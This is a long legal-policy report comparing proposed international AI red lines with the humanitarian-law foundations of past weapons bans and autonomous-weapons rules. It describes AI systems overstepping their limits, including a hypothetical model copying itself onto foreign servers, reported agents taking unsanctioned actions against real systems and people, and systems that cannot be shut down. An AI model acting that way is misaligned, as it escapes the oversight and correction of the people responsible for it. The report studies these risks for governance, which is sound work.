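# Legal foundations for AI red lines, compared with the humanitarian law behind weapons bans

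## Red lines, sources of law and what a legal foundation does

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specific AI use or behaviour, meant to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it. Since at least 2024, scientists and campaigners have asked states to agree on such prohibitions internationally. They often cite the treaties against biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines as proof that governments can do it. Those bans built on international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought and already restrained the choice of weapons before the treaties were written. Much of what people fear from AI would happen in peacetime, inside a company, with no weapon involved, and it is far from obvious that IHL has anything to offer there.

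This report tests the comparison on three families of red line. The first concerns autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022), which acts as guardian of IHL, recommends prohibiting those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force against persons. It recommends regulating the rest. The second family concerns loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose actions matter to them. The third concerns uplift for biological and chemical weapons, meaning how much access to an AI system increases someone's ability to make or use such a weapon, beyond what other sources already provide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC)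 already ban the weapons themselves.

Official warnings tend to group uplift and loss of control together. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". These are very different legal problems. A state can prosecute a malicious user, but when a system does harm on its own, there may be nobody who intended it, and lawyers have to look for somebody who had a duty to prevent it.

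### The Global Call and its wording

The best-known campaign is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised it. According to the press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed by the launch; the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The Call is short and does not specify what should be banned. Its signatories ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

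The more specific wording comes from the frequently asked questions on the campaign's website, which the organisers have edited since the launch. They define red lines there as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". One example would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". In a note above the examples, the organisers say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so the ban on self-replicating AI is an illustration rather than a demand of the Global Call.

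Neither example was new. The organisers trace the termination principle to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, and the rule on replication to a consensus among Chinese and American scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, contains an earlier version of the replication rule. It rules out any system that can replicate or upgrade itself without human approval and help, and its definition of replication includes building a new system at least as capable as the original. The two bans differ slightly. If a laboratory authorised its AI agents to train a successor and then left them to do it alone, it would seem to break the 2024 rule but not the campaign's.

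The organisers sort their examples into banned uses and banned behaviours. A banned use is something people may not do with a system, such as mass surveillance or killing with a weapon that no human meaningfully controls. A banned behaviour is something the system itself must never do, whoever instructs it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of biological weapons. Developers would have to build systems that refuse every request for help with weaponisation, including requests from users who try to trick them. The campaign's list of behaviours includes self-replication, termination and help with weapons of mass destruction, although in the last case a human is usually the one who wants the weapon.

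Legal duties, however, fall on people and institutions, so a treaty cannot forbid a model to copy itself, but it can forbid someone to build, release or keep running a model that might. A behavioural red line therefore becomes a legal duty on developers to show in advance that their systems will stay within it. The companion post concedes that developers probably cannot show this for many current language models. National law has mostly taken the opposite approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules in places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

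CeSIA and The Future Society, two of the Call's organisers, have since joined AI Safety Connect in making a more pointed request to governments. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, the three groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) "until it can be done safely". They want a common threshold with independent verification, an authority that can enforce it, auditors who set the scope of their own tests, and mechanisms for shutting systems down in a crisis. A limit that ends once the activity is safe looks more like a moratorium than a red line in the strict sense. It may also be easier to defend in law, since many legal duties already vary with the risk.

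### What counts as loss of control

Writers on AI do not agree on what loss of control means. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report reserved the term for systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". If a company could not stop one of its models for an afternoon but then succeeded, it would have lost control under the European wording but probably not under the Report's. The 2026 edition also seems to emphasise recovery, since ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as describing control that may be expensive or even impossible to regain.

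In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some definitions require superintelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. They also differ on whether what is lost is oversight or control. The paper proposes a scale based on severity and persistence. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. The paper also quotes a US Senate bill whose definition includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Read literally, a ban using that definition would cover everyday malfunctions. If a ban covered only strict loss of control, nobody would be left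 to enforce it after a breach, so it would have to apply to some earlier event.

The dispute has widened in 2026. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take the developer's point of view and say that control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They exclude cases in which people gradually hand over decisions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, criticizes the standard definitions for assuming that a system crosses a threshold at some moment, since control can also be lost gradually through drift and dependency.

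Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers never define control. They themselves define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause that loss. The definition may well be better at capturing what people care about, but it would be nearly unusable in a prohibition because it depends on whether people get what they want, not on anything a developer did. For that reason, the definition given earlier, about directing, correcting and shutting down a system, stays close to the European wording. It also does not require the loss to be permanent.

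### Where international law comes from

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, is the usual starting point for identifying the sources of international law. It lists treaties, custom and general principles as the law the court applies, and judicial decisions and scholarly writing as aids to determining that law.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. A red-line treaty without the United States and China would not bind the two countries where, as Schwab and colleagues note, companies build most of the leading general-purpose models. Treaties do have one advantage for a new technology. Courts read them by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and the parties can later agree on how to read a term, so an old treaty may cover a tool its drafters never imagined.

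Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. These rules bind states without a treaty, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. There is hardly any state practice on self-replicating AI, and concern alone cannot create a custom. An argument from custom therefore has to show that a general rule states already accept, such as the no-harm rule on damage to other states, also covers self-replicating AI.

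General principles are ideas common to the world's legal systems, such as good faith or the duty to repair damage one has wrongfully caused. Judges use them mainly to fill gaps in the law. Lawyers disagree about whether such principles can also arise within international law itself, and a court would be bold to derive a ban on a technology from one.

Many other texts bind nobody. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared in September 2026 with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China. It declares that AI must remain under human control and that its development and use must comply with international law, but it prohibits nothing. The same month, Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the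 UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked for agreed red lines at the Human Rights Council. On 23 November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Such texts can affect the law indirectly. They may show what states believe the law to be, and they sometimes lead to a treaty, as the General Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space led to the Outer Space Treaty four years later. No treaty followed the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which the Global Call lists among its precedents. The General Assembly adopted that declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, after an attempt at a treaty had failed. The campaign also claims that AI red lines "already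 exist", but its evidence combines binding law, such as the EU AI Act, with a non-binding UNESCO recommendation and voluntary company pledges.

### Why most of the duties are duties to regulate

Private companies build most frontier AI, but international law applies mainly to states. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission completed articles that set out when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that under Article 4, the conduct of a state's own organs counts as the conduct of the state, whatever carried out the individual action. An attack by a state's army is therefore the state's conduct even if software chose when to launch it.

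Article 8, which covers private actors, is much harder to satisfy. A state is responsible for their conduct if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for the contra rebels, the ICJ required "effective control". Financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole was not enough. A war crimes tribunal applied a looser test of "overall control" in *Tadić* (1999), but the Commission's commentary follows the ICJ.

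Subsidies, defence contracts and government testing before release seem to fall well short of that. Suppose a company trains a model for its own purposes, and the model copies itself onto servers abroad and does damage there. The company's home state would not normally be responsible for the act itself, but it may still have broken a duty of its own. In the *Tehran Hostages* case (1980), for example, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing in its treaty duty to protect the American embassy, although it did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran. It also held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation once the government had endorsed it.

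Failure to protect is the part that matters for AI companies. A state must already have a duty to regulate, supervise or prevent, and it breaches that duty by failing to act. Often this is a duty of due diligence, which requires the efforts expected of a responsible state and is judged by the state's conduct, not by the result. Such a duty could change a lot of what governments do, since Schwab and colleagues found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

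### Three things people call a legal foundation

People who say that a red line has a legal foundation may mean that an existing rule already prohibits the conduct. For example, a state that produces nerve agent for war breaches the Chemical Weapons Convention whether or not an AI system helped with the chemistry. A red line on such conduct would not forbid anything new, though it could make the prohibition more specific or easier to enforce.

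They may mean instead that a principle justifies a new prohibition. Human Rights Watch (2016) invoked the Martens Clause in this way against weapons without meaningful human control. The clause keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty rule covers a case. Used this way, the clause gives governments a reason to write a rule, but they must still write it. Whether the clause can do more is disputed.

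Or they may mean an institution that can support a prohibition, such as a forum for negotiating it, an inspection body, or a regular meeting at which states must answer questions. The institution and the rule can exist separately. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, but have not yet agreed on a ban. The BWC bans biological weapons but has no body to verify compliance.

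Keeping the three apart makes the legal basis for each family of red line easier to see. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2025) reports on a closed discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025. On chemical, biological and nuclear threats, several participants preferred to anchor red lines in treaties such as the BWC and CWC, partly through court rulings that would extend them to AI, because new treaties might be weaker. On autonomous weapons, several wanted to present the lines as necessary interpretations of IHL and advance them through existing UN processes. On loss of control, the recommendations were to hold companies to their own safety policies, require more disclosure, and tie restrictions to capability milestones, but they included no treaty. These ideas do not represent a consensus of those present, but they show a clear gap in the legal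 basis for red lines on loss of control. The leaders' call published by the President of the Republic of Finland also points to a gap, since its signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

### Five questions for each body of law

Any body of law that might ground a red line has to answer five questions.

1. Whom does it bind? Most international law binds states. Some of it, such as the law of war crimes, also binds individuals, and very little reaches a company directly.

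2. When does it apply? Most of IHL operates only in armed conflict, although its duty to review new weapons begins in peacetime. An AI developer could lose control of a model on an ordinary working day.

3. What conduct does it catch? The campaign's examples on replication and termination forbid *developing* certain systems. A rule about attacks, or about harm already done, starts much later in the chain.

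4. What degree of risk triggers it? Some rules require a foreseeable risk of serious harm, and the evidence on loss of control is uneven. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and called the risk "weakly plausible", by which they meant that evidence exists but has serious limits, not that the danger is unlikely. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. More recently, Schwab and colleagues note, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A government that had read those results would find it harder to plead that it could not have known.

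5. Who decides on a breach? The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution to enforce the law. The Global Call proposes an impartial verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without something of the kind, the government that judges whether a company has crossed a red line will often be the one that hopes to profit from the company's success.

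## How earlier weapons bans were justified in law

Since 1868 governments have banned a series of weapons by treaty, usually justifying the bans by one or both of two general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL). One rule protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The other mainly protects civilians by forbidding weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Both rules bind every state as customary law, so in principle a new weapon that breaks either one is illegal even without a treaty against it. But the rules alone have very rarely been enough to stop armies from keeping a weapon they valued.

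### The two general rules

According to the ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, the superfluous-injury rule concerns what a weapon does to combatants. IHL lets soldiers kill and wound each other, so it cannot forbid suffering as such. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". The test therefore compares the injury with the military purpose, and some states also ask whether another weapon would have achieved that purpose. Inevitable permanent disability counts heavily against a weapon, as does inevitable death, since a badly wounded soldier can already no longer fight.

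Beyond that, states agree on little. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to IHL, calls the rule's meaning unclear despite the ICRC's attempts to set objective criteria. Governments disagree on whether the rule alone can make a weapon illegal. France and Russia told the ICJ that states had to ban the weapon by treaty first. Most other governments set no such condition, and the judges applied the rule directly. The ICRC lists weapons that states have at some point accused of causing unnecessary suffering, from barbed lances and serrated bayonets to landmines and nuclear weapons. It finds too little agreement to conclude that all of them break the rule.

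A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes such a weapon from an indiscriminate attack, which depends on the circumstances. A commander who shells a town at random with an accurate gun carries out an indiscriminate attack, but the gun remains lawful. The case against a weapon itself has to rest on its normal or expected uses. Its defenders can use this test to argue for it, because almost any weapon has some setting, such as the open sea or an empty border strip, where it would hit only military targets.

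### Explosive bullets and gas

In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet to blow up ammunition wagons, which exploded when it hit a hard surface. A later version also exploded in soft targets, including the human body. The Russian government did not want to use this bullet on soldiers or have other armies use it, so in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg. The delegates reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers achieves this. A weapon that uselessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that aim. An ordinary bullet already disabled a man, so an explosion inside the wound added only suffering.

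The St Petersburg Declaration bound its parties to give up explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams in wars with one another. The weight limit meant that the ban covered rifle bullets but not artillery shells.

In the earliest ban, the 1868 Declaration, states prohibited one weapon for a stated reason, and they later turned that reason into a rule for all weapons. *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (2021) traces the explicit rule against superfluous injury from the Declaration through a draft code of 1874 to the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907. Greenwood, in *The Law of Weaponry*, finds only an implicit version of the rule in the Lieber Code, the Union army's instructions in the American Civil War. This history is closer to the reverse of the order that the ICRC (2017) describes, in which specific bans derive from the general rules.

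At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. Germany could then argue that the ban did not apply because it had fired no projectile. Gas had injured about a million people by the end of the war, so its effects no longer had to be predicted.

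The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of asphyxiating, poisonous and similar gases in war, whatever the means of delivery. The ICRC traces the ban to the rule against superfluous injury, citing Australian, French and German military manuals. The parties appealed more broadly to the condemnation of gas by "the general opinion of the civilised world" and to the treaties that already prohibited it. They extended the ban to bacteriological weapons, for which they had no comparable record of casualties. But the Protocol did not ban stockpiling, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy, a party, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. States did not ban possession until the conventions of 1972, on biological weapons, and 1993, on chemical weapons.

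### Blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions

Blinding lasers are the clearest case of a weapon banned before it had victims. From 1989 the ICRC brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to establish what a laser aimed at the eyes would do. The doctors concluded that it could damage the retina beyond surgical repair. Opponents of the weapon argued that deliberately blinding a soldier for life was superfluous injury. US Army lawyers had concluded the opposite in 1988, partly because IHL lets soldiers kill an enemy outright and, they reasoned, blinding him could hardly be worse.

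Governments avoided having to settle that argument by adopting Protocol IV to the CCW in October 1995. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. It does not cover rangefinders, or lasers for disabling optical equipment, even if they blind someone by accident. The ICRC counts this protocol and the 1868 Declaration among the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament, because states acted before the weapons reached the battlefield, when full compliance was still possible. Armies also gave up little under the protocol, since they kept nearly every laser they had a use for.

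Anti-personnel mines were already in use around the world. Under a 1980 protocol to the CCW and a stricter version of May 1996, states tried to make them safer by requiring fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed live. Campaigners answered with evidence from hospitals and fields. The legal case drew on the rules against indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering, since a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, possibly decades after the war, and often leaves survivors with severe permanent disabilities. In 1996 the ICRC added a military argument by publishing a study by a retired British officer, who found that the mines' limited military value did not justify the human suffering they caused.

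Under the CCW's consensus rule, the states that most wanted to keep mines could block a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them. At the end of a conference with 50 states and 24 observers in October 1996, he invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed. They promised "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, to destroy existing stocks within four years and to clear mined land within ten. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and anti-vehicle mines remained lawful.

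Global Rift cites the latest figures from Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual research report, which show that 94 countries have finished destroying stockpiles that held more than 55 million mines. The number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. No general rule had produced comparable reductions in the decades when, as the campaigners read the law, mines were already illegal.

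The ban on cluster munitions developed in much the same way. These weapons scatter small bombs, or bomblets, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act like mines. The ICRC cites the *Martić* case, in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the 1995 firing of cluster munitions at Zagreb. When the judges reviewed the indictment in 1996, they noted that no formal provision banned cluster bombs as such, and they examined the shelling as an attack on civilians. Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 gave campaigners stronger evidence. Investigators there found that a model with a self-destruct device, which was supposed to leave about 1 percent of its bomblets unexploded, had left closer to 10 percent.

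After talks in the CCW stalled, Norway led a separate negotiation that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. Much of the difficulty was in defining the weapon. The parties excluded munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC points out that these conditions were meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area. The negotiators thus turned a general rule about discrimination into a list of features that an inspector could check.

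### The 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion

Nuclear weapons were the hardest test of the general rules. The injuries they cause were already known from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A coalition of lawyers, doctors and peace groups campaigned for a ruling through the World Court Project, and in December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) recounts the project's history.

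Some states objected to the word "permitted", telling the International Court of Justice that a state can act without permission unless it has accepted a rule against doing so. The judges thought the objection made little difference, since states had always outlawed weapons by prohibiting them rather than by withholding authorisation, and so the issue was whether a prohibition existed.

The International Court of Justice found no treaty that specifically outlawed nuclear weapons, although states had used such treaties to ban other weapons of mass destruction. It found no specific ban in customary law either. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but supporters of deterrence said that the occasion had fortunately not arisen, and denied that they had held back out of legal duty. The General Assembly had passed resolutions calling such use illegal since 1961, but several had faced substantial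 opposition. The judges also noted that in 1961 the Assembly had argued from general rules about war, which it would not have needed to do if a specific rule against nuclear weapons had existed.

That left the general rules of IHL. No state denied that they applied to nuclear weapons, and the judges cited the Martens Clause as confirmation that they did. States disagreed about whether the rules prohibited every use. Britain argued that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. Other states replied that nobody could confine the blast, heat and radiation to military targets. The judges considered nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with IHL, yet could not conclude with certainty that every use would violate it. The British side did not persuade them either, because no state had specified when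 a limited strike would be justified or shown that it would not escalate.

The fourteen judges voted separately on each finding. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) gives the results as follows.

| Finding on the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Vote |
|---|---|
| No treaty or custom specifically authorises it | Unanimous |
| No treaty or custom comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11–3 |
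| It is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | Unanimous |
| It must comply with IHL and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| It would "generally" be contrary to IHL, but the Court cannot reach a definite conclusion for extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7–7, decided by the President's casting vote |
| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

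The vote on self-defence was tied, but the seven judges who opposed the finding did so for different reasons. Three of them, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, wanted a stronger condemnation and had also voted against the statement that no comprehensive prohibition existed. Vice-President Schwebel objected that the Court had reached no opinion on the most important question about the use of force. Judge Guillaume thought that states remained free to act where the law was silent, so the Court had implicitly accepted deterrence. President Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the finding, warned against reading it as leaving room to recognise nuclear weapons as lawful.

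The ICJ's advisory opinion did not bind states, and nuclear-armed states kept their arsenals. At conferences in 2013 and 2014, states that wanted a ban heard evidence that no state or relief organisation could cope with the immediate aftermath of a nuclear explosion. In July 2017, two decades after the opinion, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. In the preamble, the parties declared that any use of nuclear weapons would be contrary to IHL, which went further than the ICJ's conclusion.

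### What the successful bans had in common

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, interpret the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as claims that some risks are "categorically intolerable". This interpretation is close to what campaigners mean by an AI red line, but it fits the finished treaties better than the arguments behind them. Under the superfluous-injury rule, governments compared a weapon's harm with its military usefulness, and they agreed to absolute bans most easily when that usefulness seemed small.

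The successful bans also covered weapons that negotiators could define, such as projectiles under 400 grams or mines that a person sets off. Doctors had either treated the injuries these weapons caused or could predict them with confidence. Nuclear weapons are easy enough to define, and their effects are well known, but the states that own them consider them militarily valuable. The ICRC blames slow progress on both mines and nuclear disarmament on the reluctance of military powers to give up a weapon before their potential adversaries do.

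Blinding lasers are the most encouraging precedent for campaigners who want red lines on AI before a disaster, because governments acted on a prediction. However, eye surgeons already understood how a laser damages a retina, and the studies of loss of control that Uuk and colleagues graded as "weakly plausible" evidence are far less conclusive. The companies building frontier models also see far more value in them than governments saw in blinding lasers.

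### Leaving the mines treaty

Governments can revise their judgment that a weapon has limited military value, because it depends on what they expect of the next war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Global Rift, 162 states remain in the treaty.

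*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines why Finland gave up mines and then took them back. It cites political shifts in Finland and the United States, Finnish demography and economics, and above all new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine. This suggests the earlier argument that mines had limited value was sincere enough but depended on assumptions about how Russia would fight.

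Finland is preparing to produce landmines again. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports a plan to buy one million for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. The timing is awkward because Finland's president had published the leaders' call for control of frontier AI only weeks earlier.

Mines had not become less cruel when the five states chose to leave the Ottawa treaty. According to Landmine Monitor figures that Global Rift cites, mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest toll since 2020, and at least 84 percent of the victims were civilians. The five states remain bound by the general rules of IHL and by the 1996 protocol on mines. If those rules already banned anti-personnel mines, these governments would gain nothing by leaving the treaty. They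 evidently believe that they can lay mines lawfully once they are outside it. Humanitarian principles gave them reasons to accept a ban, but the ban itself came from the treaty.

The treaty also lets a party withdraw on six months' notice, but a party that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which cannot withdraw this way while it is fighting, says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

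## Distinction, proportionality and precautions as grounds for banning autonomous weapons

No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class, so anyone who considers them unlawful has to argue from general rules. The rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature prohibits some of them. Most of the legal argument concerns the rules on how armies carry out attacks, which limit whom they may target and how much civilian harm they may accept, and require careful checks beforehand. Critics say nobody can follow these rules if a machine picks the targets.

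### The rules on attacks

States wrote the modern version of these rules into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Under article 48, the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective or uses a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. Article 41 protects enemy soldiers who have surrendered, fallen into the attacker's hands or become too badly wounded to defend themselves.

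Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which article 57 repeats. The rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that none of these rules forbids an attack merely because the attacker knows it will kill civilians.

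Article 57 requires precautions. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, but *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law.

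Article 36 applies much earlier, requiring a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the nearest thing in IHL to the testing that AI campaigners want before a model's release, but it would be a weak template for such testing. Each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. A private developer's product is reviewed only once a government takes an interest in it. Reviews can also go out of date, because a system that keeps learning may later behave differently from the version the reviewers tested.

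### The argument for a ban

The legal case against autonomous weapons has four steps.

1. Distinction, proportionality and precautions require judgements about the particular situation.
2. A machine cannot make those judgements.
3. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, no human makes them either.
4. An attack without those judgements is unlawful, so it is unlawful to use the weapon.

The claim that no human makes the judgements follows almost directly from the definition of an autonomous weapon. Such a weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC concludes that the weapon's users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. A mine works the same way, so by this definition it is a crude autonomous weapon.

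### Can a machine judge the situation?

The ICRC supports the claim about judgement with cases in which the same act can have different legal meanings. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy is taking a direct part in the hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon launched while the bus was carrying troops could hit it after it had returned to civilian use.

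Many targets are easier to distinguish. Regular armies spend much of their effort destroying each other's equipment, and a tank is a military objective almost wherever it stands. In such fighting, Wood calls distinction "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". The ICRC accepts much of this, treating missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as military objectives "by nature", whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. But recognising a tank does not establish that attacking it would be proportionate. If the tank is next to a clinic, the decision to fire depends on who is inside the clinic and how much the tank matters to the battle at that time, and a target profile contains neither fact.

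People are harder to classify than tanks. Critics often say that a machine cannot read intentions and so cannot recognise surrender. Wood replies that soldiers do not have to read intentions either. Article 41 protects an enemy who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and Wood says that software can already recognise such movements reliably. For the wounded, he relies on the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A gunner's attack is not unlawful just because he is miles away and cannot hear a wounded man screaming, as an infantryman clearing a trench may.

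The ICRC doubts that surrender is so easy to recognise. States disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium regard it as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States regard it only as a sign of a wish to negotiate. Sensor data might also look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it to fire.

Wood seems right that nobody has to read minds, but the comparison with artillery supports his argument less than he suggests. A drone hovering close to a wounded man has a view more like an infantryman's than a gunner's. If the law judges people by the information reasonably available to them, the drone's users might have to meet the infantryman's standard, and fitting the drone with software that discards most of what its camera records would hardly excuse them.

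A ban based on what machines fail to recognise might also not last. If software came to recognise surrender better than a frightened conscript does, the same argument would favour using the machine. Russia's delegate has already made a version of this argument, telling the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce harm.

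The ICRC therefore relies on more than the limits of today's sensors. The duties in article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in its view those are always people. Software can help them by carrying out technical tasks such as matching images to a profile. But the ICRC holds that, however good the software becomes, a human must still decide whether the attack is lawful and whether the software's output is good enough to rely on, and remains accountable for both decisions.

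### When verification has to happen

If people must make these judgements, they have to do so before activating the weapon, or while supervising it afterwards. The ICRC argues that an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. It compares this to a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules about attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. It also acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

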